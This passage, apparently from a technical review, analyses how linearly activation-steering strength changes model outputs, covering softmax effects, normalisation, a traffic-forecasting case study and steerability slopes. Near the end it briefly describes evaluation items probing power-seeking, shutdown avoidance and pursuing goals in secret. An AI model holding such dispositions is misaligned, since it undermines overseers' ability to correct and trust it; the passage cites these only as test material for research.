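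They separately define the steering direction, e, as the direction between contexts that differ only in how likely they make the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that e·g is positive and that e is at right angles to the probe direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding λe therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" linearly in λ, by αλ(e·g), and leaves the log-odds of those other concepts unchanged.

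The two directions are generally different vectors. Park and colleagues convert g into the other vector by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output rows. This step needs stronger assumptions. There must be enough independent concepts to span the whole space, and for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept must be statistically independent of its value on another.

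They tested the result on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Word pairs lined up along a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", a strength of 0.2 along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. The log-odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. The experiment could test the direction and its side effects, but not whether the response was a straight line, because at this layer the log-odds of any two words are linear in h by construction. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that right angles between unrelated concepts turn up practically everywhere, so finding them does little to support the theory.

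### Two answers and a sigmoid

When the readout is a probability, the softmax turns the straight line into a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In the simplest case, m = λ, the probability is 0.018, 0.119, 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982 at λ = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. It rises almost four times as much in each of the two middle steps as in each of the outer ones, yet Pearson's r is 0.979.

The curve's steepness is the slope in logits multiplied by p(1 − p). This product peaks at p = 0.5 and is about fourteen times smaller at p = 0.018, so measured linearity depends on the prompt's starting probability. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 per unit of λ on two prompts, and the experimenter tests whole-number strengths from −2 to 2. For a prompt that starts at 50%, r is 0.997. For one that starts at 1.8%, the probabilities rise from 0.002 to 0.119 along a curve that keeps getting steeper, and r is 0.90.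 Because m responds identically on both prompts, converting the probabilities back to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes the difference in r.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this into a model that they can fit to data. They treat the answer as a sign of how strongly the language model "believes" in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the persona, and steering shifts the prior belief. With N examples, their formula is:

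log-odds = aλ + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant a measures the effect of steering, b is the starting belief, and γ and α describe how fast evidence accumulates. The term aλ comes from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. If h is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a logistic classifier along one of them gives the probability of the answer, then each unit added along that direction raises the log-odds by the same amount.

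The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas. Each question asked the model whether it would say a certain statement, and "Yes" matched the persona for half the questions. The tests covered 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10 and up to 128 examples per prompt. On strengths held out of the fit, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for a set of traits that the model already tended to endorse.

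This correlation supports a straight line in λ less strongly than it appears to. It covers a grid of strengths and example counts, so it partly reflects how well the formula predicts the effect of the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues also fit the model to averages over many prompts, so they did not test whether the response is linear for any single prompt. The sigmoid held only from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 0.5.

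### Many words competing

A behaviour such as joy can show up in many words, and with more than two possible outputs, the softmax can make a word's probability rise and then fall as steering strength increases. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves this for a deliberately simple model. Its vocabulary splits into groups of equal size, one per concept. Each training context contains words from a single group, and every word is more likely after contexts from its own group than after others. Each context has its own freely adjustable vector h, which an output matrix and a softmax turn into word probabilities. The trained model matches the training probabilities exactly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

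Logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, so steering moves the logit of word z in a straight line with slope:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z) over negative contexts)

Since probabilities must sum to 1, what matters is how a word's slope compares with the others:

dp(z)/dλ = p(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

Here M̄ is the average slope, weighted by the words' current probabilities. As λ grows, words with larger slopes gain weight and M̄ rises. A word gains probability while its slope is above M̄ and loses probability once M̄ rises past its slope. The table shows an invented three-word example, rounded to two decimals.

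| Word | Slope | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| happy | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| the | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Both joy words | | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, each word's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the words with the largest or smallest slope. Even a word for the target concept, such as "happy", becomes less likely once "joyful" becomes dominant. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it.

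A second theorem shows that the target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve as λ increases, but the curve need not be an exact sigmoid. In the table, the log-odds of the two joy words together rise by 1.16, 1.34, 1.57 and 1.78 at successive steps, even though the log-odds between any two individual words change linearly with λ. The straight line that Bigelow and colleagues assume for "Yes" against "No" therefore need not hold for a behaviour that many words can express.

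Under the third theorem, steering with a small λ raises the model's average prediction loss on its training data by ½λ² times the average variance of M(z) within a context. The increase has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss. Near zero, doubling λ therefore doubles the change in the logits and quadruples the increase in loss. A real model that has not reached its minimum could also have a small linear term, positive or negative.

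Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy. Single words showed the predicted peaks, and the loss was U-shaped around zero. The share of answers that a judge model labelled as showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and broke the pattern. At very large strengths, the words with extreme slopes dominated when the slopes came from the final layer, but generally not when they came from a middle layer. This failure at middle layers is not surprising, because the theory has no layers between the steering and the output.

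Because words compete for probability, steering can also change the probability of an unrelated word. Suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have logits 2, 0 and 1, and each unit of λ lowers "father" by 1 and raises "mother" by 1. The logit of "mother" minus that of "father" is −2, 0 and 2 at λ = 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "friend" goes from 24% to 33% and back to 24%, although its logit stays at 1. Park, Nief and colleagues found this kind of effect in Gemma-3-4B (*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, 2026). When they steered verbs towards the third person, the unrelated word "to" gained substantial probability partway through.

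They trace the problem to adding a probe's weights directly to h, which treats a direction meant for reading activations as one for moving them. Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps and recalculates the direction at each one from the covariance of the output rows under the model's current probabilities. It moved the target concept while disturbing other words less, but its path through activation space is a curve, so no single λv reproduces it. Plain addition sometimes did nearly as well, often when the direction was a difference of means.

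### Normalisation

Most current models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step and before the output matrix. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides h by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm subtracts the entries' average first. With either method, later steps receive the activation's direction but almost no information about its length.

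Adding λv changes direction less and less as λ grows. If v is at right angles to h, the cosine of the angle between v and the steered activation h′ is:

cos(v, h′) = λ|v| / √(|h|² + λ²|v|²)

With |h| = 10 and |v| = 1, strengths of 1 and 2 give cosines of 0.10 and 0.20, which are nearly proportional to λ. Strengths of 10, 20 and 40 give 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. Doubling the strength from 20 to 40 adds only 0.08 because h′ already points almost entirely along v. The cosine stops being nearly proportional to λ when λ|v| is no longer small compared with |h|, which is a reason to report strengths as a fraction of the activation's length.

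Normalisation can also reverse a response. Leaving aside constants, the logit difference after RMSNorm is (w·h + λ w·v) / √(|h|² + λ²|v|²) when v and h are perpendicular. If w·h and w·v are both positive, meaning the model already leans towards the target answer and v pushes it further, this expression peaks at:

λ* = (w·v)|h|² / ((w·h)|v|²)

With the lengths above, w·h = 5 and w·v = 1, the response starts at 0.5, peaks at 1.12 when λ = 20, and then falls towards 1. Beyond the peak, more steering shrinks the contribution from the part of h that already supported the answer. If h opposes the answer instead, there is no peak at positive strengths, so the response to the same vector can level off on one prompt and reverse on another.

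For an actual transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if every token is steered, the logits converge to those of the normalised steering vector alone as λ grows, so the prompt has no effect in the limit. This happens because the residual stream carries λv to the output, while the later layers, which work from normalised inputs, can add only a bounded amount. The convergence probably explains the drift towards 0.5 that Bigelow and colleagues saw, since "Yes" was the matching answer to half of their questions and a model that gives the same answer to every question would therefore average 0.5.

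If later layers respond mainly to direction, it makes sense to control the angle instead of λ. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes trained on the raw activations, while probes given only the length performed close to chance.

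They then chose a separate strength for each token, so that every steered activation had the same cosine γ with the steering vector. For an activation of length r that starts at right angles to a steering vector of length one, the required strength is rγ/√(1 − γ²). Raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.3 takes an extra 0.21r of strength, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 takes an extra 0.40r. The required strength is proportional to r, so a fixed strength λ turns long activations less than short ones. This matters most in the Gemma model, where lengths varied far more between texts than in the Llama and Qwen models.

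Length still affected the quality of the text. With γ fixed at 0.7, making the steered activations 20% longer than the originals cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold both the steered concept and the rest of the context. A simpler explanation may be that the next layer receives the same normalised input and adds the same update, which turns a longer vector less. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at one layer per model and tried only four values of γ, too few to show whether behaviour changes more linearly with angle than with λ.

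### The layers in between

Most experimenters add v well before the output, and every later layer is a nonlinear function of what it receives. Write F(h) for the logit difference that results from activation h at the steered layer. For small steps:

F(h + λv) ≈ F(h) + λ(∇F(h)·v)

The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F changes with each entry of h. When the output is a vector, such as a later layer's activations, the gradients of its entries stack into a matrix called the Jacobian. The gradient replaces w in the slope, but unlike w it depends on h, so each prompt has its own initial slope, which may be negative on some prompts. Anti-steerable inputs should therefore be expected in a nonlinear network, even if the concept has a single direction.

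The approximation leaves out a term of size ½λ²(vᵀHv), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Relative to the part it keeps, the error grows in proportion to λ. The feed-forward layers of Llama and many other models show how it arises, because they multiply together two quantities that both depend on h. Suppose one is 2, the other is 1, and each rises by 1 per unit of λ. Their product is:

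(2 + λ)(1 + λ) = 2 + 3λ + λ²

The straight-line approximation keeps 2 + 3λ. It misses 3% of the change at λ = 0.1, 25% at λ = 1 and 40% at λ = 2. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the first-order formulas for these layers and for LayerNorm, and recommends small steering strengths because the error grows with λ.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) relies on the same approximation to extract steering vectors from LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weights. Its method computes the initial rate at which the activations change as the adapter's strength rises from zero. This rate differs between prompts, so the method averages it over a sample. To steer towards two behaviours at once, it adds their vectors together. Adding them also works only if the second derivatives are small, since otherwise the effect of one vector depends on how much of the other is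 present.

Theory doesn't predict how far the straight part extends in a given model. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) measures this for changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. At the size of weight change used in its experiments, the first-order prediction of the logits reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the most likely token, and agreement fell as the weight changes grew. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the accuracy of the logit lens as its main predictor, but also measures how much the later layers amplify a random nudge 1% as long as the activation. Strong amplification suggests that steering at that layer will be unpredictable.

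A small Hessian doesn't help if the concept lies along a curve. If the seven days of the week sat evenly around a circle, the straight path from Tuesday to Friday would cut through the inside, and its midpoint would be 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares a straight path with one fitted to the curve on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", using 50 points along each path. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight path, but moved through the days in order on the curved one.

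*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses one formula for both the straight-line response and its breakdown. It assumes that normal activations lie on or near a surface, and that the further steering pushes an activation off that surface, the less able later layers are to process it. The log-odds of the target behaviour then combine a term that grows with λ and a "validity" factor that shrinks from 1 towards 0. For instance, the invented function λ/(1 + λ²/100) is close to λ at small strengths, peaks at 5 when λ = 10 and falls to 4 at λ = 20, much like the rise and fall that experimenters see in free text. The formula fits the measured log-odds well in several settings. But the decay is assumed, and its parameters are fitted to the curves, so the good fit doesn't show that leaving the surface causes the decline.

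## An experiment with a measurable output: speed control in motion forecasting

Studies of language models rarely report Pearson's r, R-squared and the straightness index for the same steering vector, let alone alongside probing accuracy. Taş and Wagner report all four, but for transformers that predict where a car, cyclist or pedestrian will go over the next few seconds. They use a short record of the road user's movement, together with nearby lanes and traffic lights. These models process no text, so the results may not carry over to language models.

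Traffic forecasts are useful here because their output has units. A forecast lists positions at known times, so anyone can compute the speed from it, and a 50% drop in speed means the same thing at every steering strength. Unlike free text, the forecast doesn't need a judge, whose scale might be uneven, and there is no softmax between the model and the readout.

The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, defended December 2025), adds tests at much larger steering strengths and the formula for the vectors.

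### From speed classes to a steering vector

Taş and Wagner probed three models, Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion, and measured linearity on RedMotion. Its activations have 128 entries, compared with 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. RedMotion encodes past movement with three modules in sequence, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Most of the data came from Waymo Open Motion, a dataset of recorded traffic scenes that gives the model 1.1 seconds of past movement in 11 time steps.

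Speed is continuous, but probes and contrast pairs require classes, so the researchers sorted the recordings into low speed (below 25 km/h), moderate (25 to 50 km/h), high (above 50 km/h) and backwards. They trained linear probes to distinguish the four classes while the forecasting model was training. They blocked the probes' errors from influencing the model so that the probes could measure how separable the classes became without making them more separable.

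To build the steering vector, they paired low-speed with high-speed examples, took the activations at the last past time step after module 2, and subtracted low from high. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to one unit-length direction, which Wagner's formula defines as the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the differences. Because every difference runs from low to high, the formula, taken literally, discards the average gap between the classes and finds the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing the signs of the differences. The direction could still be speed, since some pairs are further apart in speed than others, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

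The resulting vectors are not very specific. The speed vector lies only 11.5 degrees from an acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from a pedestrian-to-vehicle vector, whereas two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually 80 to 100 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected the similarity, because vehicles and accelerating road users both move faster. Alternatively, all the pairs may share one dominant direction of variation, whatever their labels. In either case, a curve of speed against steering strength cannot show whether the vector changes speed alone or also makes the model represent a pedestrian more like a car.

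They then tried to improve the vector with a sparse autoencoder. They encoded the high-speed and low-speed activations, ran the principal component analysis on the differences between the resulting codes, and decoded the resulting component into a vector with 128 entries. The decoder also adds a constant offset. Subtracting one decoded activation from another would cancel this offset, but their formula decodes the component only once, so the offset remains. The finished vector no longer has length one, so the size of a unit of steering strength depends on the autoencoder.

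### The sweep and its scores

To steer a forecast, Taş and Wagner multiplied the vector by a steering strength τ and added the result at all 11 past time steps. They measured the percentage change in forecast speed and kept only the strengths at which this change stayed within ±50%, because that range covers about one standard deviation of speed for each type of road user. Vehicles, for example, have a mean speed of about 12 metres per second and a standard deviation of about 5.

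The ±50% window spans about 100 percentage points of speed change for every vector, while the range of steering strengths varies. It also leaves out strengths at which the response might flatten. Speed cannot fall by more than 100% unless the vehicle reverses, so any straight downward trend must eventually end. The window stops well before that point, so the scores describe the usable middle of the curve.

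The table gives the main results for Waymo, with the approximate range of τ on the published plots and r² for comparison.

| Source of the vector | Plotted range of τ | r | r² | Reported R-squared | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain principal component | −40 to 40 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Sparse autoencoder | −40 to 40 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Convolutional sparse autoencoder | −200 to 150 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.383 | 0.991 |
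| Same, with JumpReLU | −80 to 60 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.861 | 0.978 |
| Koopman autoencoder | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.991 | 0.982 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

The convolutional version slides small filters along the activation instead of connecting every entry to every other. JumpReLU is an activation function that sets values below a small threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Adding it to the ordinary sparse autoencoder raised R-squared from 0.984 to 0.986 and did not change the other two scores. The Koopman autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and learns a code in which one matrix multiplication predicts the next time step. The code is therefore linear in time, which is a different property from responding linearly to τ.

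All five vectors, including the plain one, gave a nearly straight response in the window. Taş and Wagner conclude that enforcing sparsity makes the response more linear, but the gain is small. The share of variance that a straight line leaves unexplained fell from 2.4% to 1.4%. The Koopman autoencoder achieved about half of that gain without a sparsity penalty, while the convolutional sparse autoencoders achieved almost none. A sparse autoencoder that reuses its encoder weights in the decoder did not achieve the gain, with an r of 0.987.

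They also chose the autoencoder's size using the same scores they report. Of six sizes from 16 to 512 units, 128 did best, with an r of 0.993, and the four other sizes above 16 all scored 0.990 or 0.991. The tables have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.002 or 0.003 would remain after retraining the autoencoder.

### Why one R-squared is negative

For at least the Koopman vector and the convolutional autoencoder, R-squared must compare the response with something other than its own least-squares line. R-squared for that line would equal r², which is 0.982 (0.991²) for the Koopman vector and 0.972 for the autoencoder, but the reported values are −0.057 and 0.383.

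The obvious candidate is the line on which the percentage change equals τ. Taş and Wagner note that their sparse-autoencoder vector nearly follows this line, with τ = −50 giving a change of roughly −50%, and that this improves R-squared. Using this line would also explain the Koopman score. When τ never exceeds 0.08 in size and the speed changes by up to 50%, using τ as the prediction is practically the same as predicting no change. R-squared is then −(m/s)², where m is the mean change and s is the standard deviation of the changes. A mean about 7 percentage points away from zero would produce −0.057.

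The convolutional autoencoder's vector doesn't fit this explanation. Its τ is several times the percentage change in speed, so if τ is the prediction, the plotted range implies an R-squared of roughly −6, not the published 0.383. Using the speed change to predict τ instead gives about 0.43 for this vector and 0.87 for its JumpReLU version, close to the published 0.383 and 0.861. But that calculation would give the Koopman vector an R-squared near −500,000, so neither rule reproduces all the scores.

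Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the formula. The group's code repository, KIT-MRT's *FutureMotion*, refers readers to notebooks for reproducing the results, and the calculation there should settle the question. The published numbers alone support only the narrower conclusion that this R-squared depends on the scale of τ. Adding JumpReLU to the convolutional autoencoder shrank the range of τ from about 350 units to 140 and raised R-squared from 0.383 to 0.861, while r barely changed. Taş and Wagner also attribute the low scores to the range of τ.

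An experimenter can change that scale at will. Dividing the Koopman vector by 700 and multiplying every τ by 700 would leave every steered forecast unchanged, but the range of τ would become −56 to 42, and R-squared would rise to about 0.97 under either of the two rules above. The factor of 700 shows how unusual the original scale was. Taş and Wagner describe the Koopman range as about 100 times smaller than the sparse autoencoder's, but the axes of their plots imply that it is nearly 600 times smaller.

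A user may still prefer a vector with a one-to-one scale, where setting −30 gives a 30% reduction, but anyone who has measured the response curve can get the same convenience by rescaling the vector once. On this evidence, the gap between R-squared values of −0.057 and 0.984 mostly reflects the length of the vector rather than the difference between failure and success.

### A straightness of 1.000

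Taş and Wagner say that the range of τ lowers R-squared "but does not affect the straightness index". The claim about the index is wrong if they applied the standard definition to the plotted curve, because rescaling only one axis changes the index.

The Koopman curve is about 0.14 units wide and 100 percentage points high. With those dimensions, any response that never reverses scores at least 0.9986, even one that stays flat and then rises in a single jump. The perfect score of 1.000 is therefore almost no evidence that equal steps in τ produce equal changes in speed.

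An invented curve isolates the effect of the scale. On this curve, the speed changes by −50, −35, 0, 35 and 50% at five evenly spaced strengths. If the strengths run from −50 to 50, r is 0.989 and the straightness is 0.980, close to the published scores for the plain vector. Stretching the range to 350 units, as for the convolutional autoencoder, raises the straightness to 0.994, and shrinking it to 0.14 units raises it to 1.000. In all three cases, the curve bends by the same amount and r is 0.989.

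The published scores follow this pattern: 0.981 for the plain vector, 0.991 for the convolutional and 1.000 for the Koopman. The vectors' curves may also differ in shape, but scale alone is enough to produce this ranking. Of the three measures in the table, only r can be compared between vectors with different ranges of τ. The sparse autoencoder ranks first on r, and the Koopman autoencoder is a close second.

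### Using the calibration curve

A response curve is useful if a steering strength read from it produces the intended change. Taş and Wagner tested this on artificially slowed traffic. They took the first half of each true future path in the Waymo validation data and stretched it over the full period, which cut the speeds by about half. The unmodified model, trained on normal traffic, predicted movement that was too fast. The calibration curve indicated a correction of τ = −50.

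The average distance between the true path and the nearest of the model's six forecasts fell from 3.27 without steering to 1.17 at τ = −50. It was 1.69 at −30 and 1.81 at −70, so −50, the strength from the curve, gave the lowest error of the three. The error at the end of the path was also lowest at −50, falling from 4.62 without steering to 1.80. The miss rate, which is the share of forecasts that end too far from the truth, fell from 0.580 to 0.236 at −50, but was slightly lower at −30. An error measure that also accounts for the model's confidence was lowest at −70.

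The test is coarse because it used only three strengths, and its artificial slow drivers, unlike real ones, had not been driving slowly beforehand. But it checks the size of the effect on a task where a wrong strength makes the forecasts measurably worse. Neither r nor the straightness index can do this, because both stay the same when the response is twice as strong as intended.

Wagner also tested strengths from −200 to 200, far beyond the ±50% window, to see when forecasts become unrealistic. Wagner measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and tortuosity, the inverse of a path's straightness index. Both reached about the level of real traffic near τ = 60 and then seemed to level off. At −200, the tortuosity of pedestrian paths rose above 2, which Wagner considers very winding and probably unrealistic, since a semicircular U-turn has a tortuosity of about 1.6.

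The high ratio at −200 may partly come from low speed. KIT-MRT report that almost everyone in the repository's demonstration scene stands still at τ = −100. When a forecast barely moves, its ends are close together, so a small wobble can produce a large tortuosity. Real pedestrians in the Waymo data already have an average tortuosity of 1.87.

In the same scene, road users have different response curves. At τ = 85, parked vehicles begin to move, while the pedestrian no longer gets faster. KIT-MRT suspect that the model has learned an upper limit for walking speed. A percentage change is also undefined for road users whose predicted speed is zero, and 28% of the Waymo examples are stationary. A calibration curve for a whole dataset can therefore be nearly straight even though some road users in it respond quite differently.

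### Probing accuracy on two datasets

Taş and Wagner argue that a steering vector can be precise only if the classes are already well separated in the activations. For evidence, they trained a second RedMotion model on Argoverse 2 Forecasting, another collection of traffic recordings, with the same lengths of past and future movement as in Waymo. They then compared the two models' plain principal-component vectors.

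On Waymo, the speed probe was 94.5% accurate, and the vector had an r of 0.988, an R-squared of 0.969 and a straightness of 0.981. On Argoverse 2, the probe was 75.3% accurate, and the vector had an r of 0.877, an R-squared of 0.275 and a straightness of 0.891. The conclusion, given in the table's heading, is that "higher probing accuracy enables higher linearity measures."

The gap in probing accuracy between Waymo and Argoverse 2 remains after accounting for their different class sizes. A probe that always predicted "low speed" would be right about 62% of the time on Waymo and 53% on Argoverse 2. The trained probes made about 85% fewer errors than this baseline on Waymo and 47% fewer on Argoverse 2.

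They also compared class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, which measures separability without training a classifier. For two classes with mean activations μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂² around them, it is:

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2|μ₁ − μ₂|²)

Lower values mean that activations vary less within each class or that the class means are farther apart. RedMotion scored 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse 2. Activations varied less within each class on Argoverse 2 (5.73, versus 10.68 on Waymo), but the class means were much closer together.

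CDNV and probing accuracy agree on these two datasets, but they can disagree, because CDNV counts variation in every direction while a linear probe can use only the directions that separate the classes. Suppose two classes in 128 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. The variance of each class is 128, so CDNV is 128/100 = 1.28, which is worse than the Waymo score. Yet a probe that splits the classes halfway between the means would make fewer than one error in a million.

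It is less clear why CDNV is higher on Argoverse 2. The conference paper attributes this to the dataset's longer record of past movement, which covers 5 seconds instead of 1.1. But Wagner gives the same value, 2.46, for the model trained with the shorter record. If Wagner is right about which model the value belongs to, the longer record can't be the cause.

More importantly, two models give only one comparison. If probing accuracy and linearity were unrelated, the model with the higher accuracy would still have the more linear response half the time. The datasets also differ in ways that could affect both scores. About half of the Argoverse 2 examples are stationary and 24% are in the backwards class, while on Waymo 28% are stationary and 4% are in the backwards class.

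The two vectors also came from different contrasts. On Waymo, Taş and Wagner paired low with high speed. On Argoverse 2 this "did not yield good results", so they paired low with moderate speed. They suspect that the different mix of speeds was the reason, and only 4% of the Argoverse 2 examples are in the high-speed class. The switch alone probably did not cause the lower scores, because on Waymo the low-to-moderate contrast did slightly better than low-to-high, with an r of 0.994 for the sparse-autoencoder vector. However, the published Argoverse 2 result was the better of at least two attempts.

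The choice of window matters more. The Argoverse 2 vector could not slow traffic by more than 3%, so a window of ±50% speed change was impossible, and the experiment used strengths from about −10 to 10 instead. This range includes the strengths meant to slow traffic, where the vector hardly works, whereas the ±50% window used for Waymo would have excluded any strengths at which the response had levelled off.

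If the response were completely flat at negative strengths and perfectly straight at positive ones, r over a symmetric range would be 0.89, and the straightness would be 0.88 for a rise of 50% over ten units of τ. The published scores are 0.877 and 0.891. The real curve may have a different shape, but these scores are what one would expect from a vector that speeds traffic up in proportion to τ and cannot slow it down. Failing to slow traffic is a serious fault in a speed control, but it is a different fault from an uneven response, and r cannot distinguish the two.

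### Other layers and speed classes

Two further experiments on Waymo avoid these differences by using one model, one dataset and the ±50% window. Taş and Wagner ran them to find good settings for the sparse-autoencoder vector, but the experiments also test whether probing accuracy predicts linearity.

| Where and how they built the vector | r | Reported R-squared | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
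| Module 2, low to high speed | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Module 1, low to high speed | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Module 0, low to high speed | 0.959 | 0.654 | 0.933 |
| Module 2, low to moderate speed | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Module 2, moderate to high speed | 0.355 | −0.734 | 0.533 |

The probes reached similar accuracy after all three modules, with the published curves for speed lying between 0.91 and 0.95. Linearity was similar after modules 1 and 2 but clearly lower after module 0, where R-squared was 0.654. Part of that drop may again come from the scale of τ, since r² was 0.920. By r², a straight line left 8% of the variance unexplained at module 0 and 1.4% at module 2, so the response was still less linear at the earlier module. Probing accuracy barely reflected this difference, plausibly because a vector added at module 0 has to pass through two more nonlinear modules, while a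 probe at module 0 reads the activations before they reach those modules.

The choice of speed classes made a much larger difference. Building the vector from moderate and high speeds lowered r to 0.355 and the straightness to 0.533. A curve that only rises or only falls has a straightness of at least 0.707, whatever the units, so raising τ must have made the forecast faster over part of the range and slower over another.

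The model, its activations and the speed probe's 94.5% accuracy were the same as before. That accuracy covers all four classes, and a probe trained only on moderate and high speeds might have been less accurate. But these two classes make up about a third of the Waymo examples, so even if all the four-class probe's errors fell there, it would still have classified about 83% of them correctly. The activations therefore contained the difference between moderate and high speed, but the method failed to turn it into a working control.

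The problem may come from how the vector is extracted. If the covariance step removes the average difference, the principal component captures whatever varies most among the pairs, which for faster vehicles may be something other than speed. A difference of means would keep the average difference. Running both methods on the moderate and high classes would show whether the problem lies in the activations or in the extraction method.

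Taş and Wagner describe separable features as necessary for precise steering, but don't claim they are sufficient. The results for module 0 and for the moderate and high classes are compatible with this claim. A model in which a probe does badly but steering is still linear would refute it. The Argoverse 2 model doesn't, because both the probe's accuracy and the linearity of steering were worse there. The experiments on a single model are more informative about whether a probe's score predicts linearity. In those experiments, the response ranged from almost straight to reversing while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

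## Sweeps of steering strength scored by answer logits

There is no convenient direct measure of a language model's behaviour, so experimenters usually ask the model a question with two possible answers. They add the steering vector at several strengths and each time record the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Each measurement takes a single pass through the model, with no text to sample or grade. Using logits also avoids the S-shaped bend that the softmax puts into probabilities.

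Tan and colleagues built their steerability slope on this design, and Braun later reused both the slope and the seven strengths.

### Forty datasets and seven strengths

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets. Most came from Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 test items for each of more than 100 traits. Their selection includes religious and political views, personality traits such as openness, and traits relevant to AI risk, such as seeking power or wanting to avoid shutdown. They used 40% of each dataset to extract the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% for testing.

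A typical item asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. Tan and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. They argue that this loses little because A and B consistently had the two highest logits. They also cite earlier work with the same kind of vector, which found that when a response begins with an option's letter, the rest usually agrees with that option.

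At each strength from −1.5 to 1.5, they averaged the logit difference over the test inputs and then fitted a least-squares line to the seven averages. They also fitted a line to each input separately. For these seven strengths, λ̄ is 0 and Sλλ is 7, so the slope is simply:

b = Σ λᵢyᵢ / 7

Grouping each positive strength with its negative counterpart shows where the number comes from. Let c(λ) be the slope of the line that joins the readouts at −λ and λ. Then:

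b = 0.64·c(1.5) + 0.29·c(1) + 0.07·c(0.5)

Nearly two thirds of the steerability slope therefore depends on the two most extreme strengths, and the readout without steering doesn't affect the slope. The invented curves below show how much the slope leaves out.

| Readout at λ = | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight curve | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
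| Step | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 inputs in 10 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 inputs in 10 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

The straight curve and the step have the same fitted slope, but only the straight curve allows gradual control. On the step, raising λ from −1.5 to 0 has no effect, raising it to 0.5 changes the readout by 2.8, and raising it further has no effect. None of the seven strengths produces half the effect. The fits differ in R-squared, which is 1 for the straight curve and 0.75 for the step.

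Averaging the last two rows with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives exactly the straight curve, even though steering moves 30% of inputs in the wrong direction.

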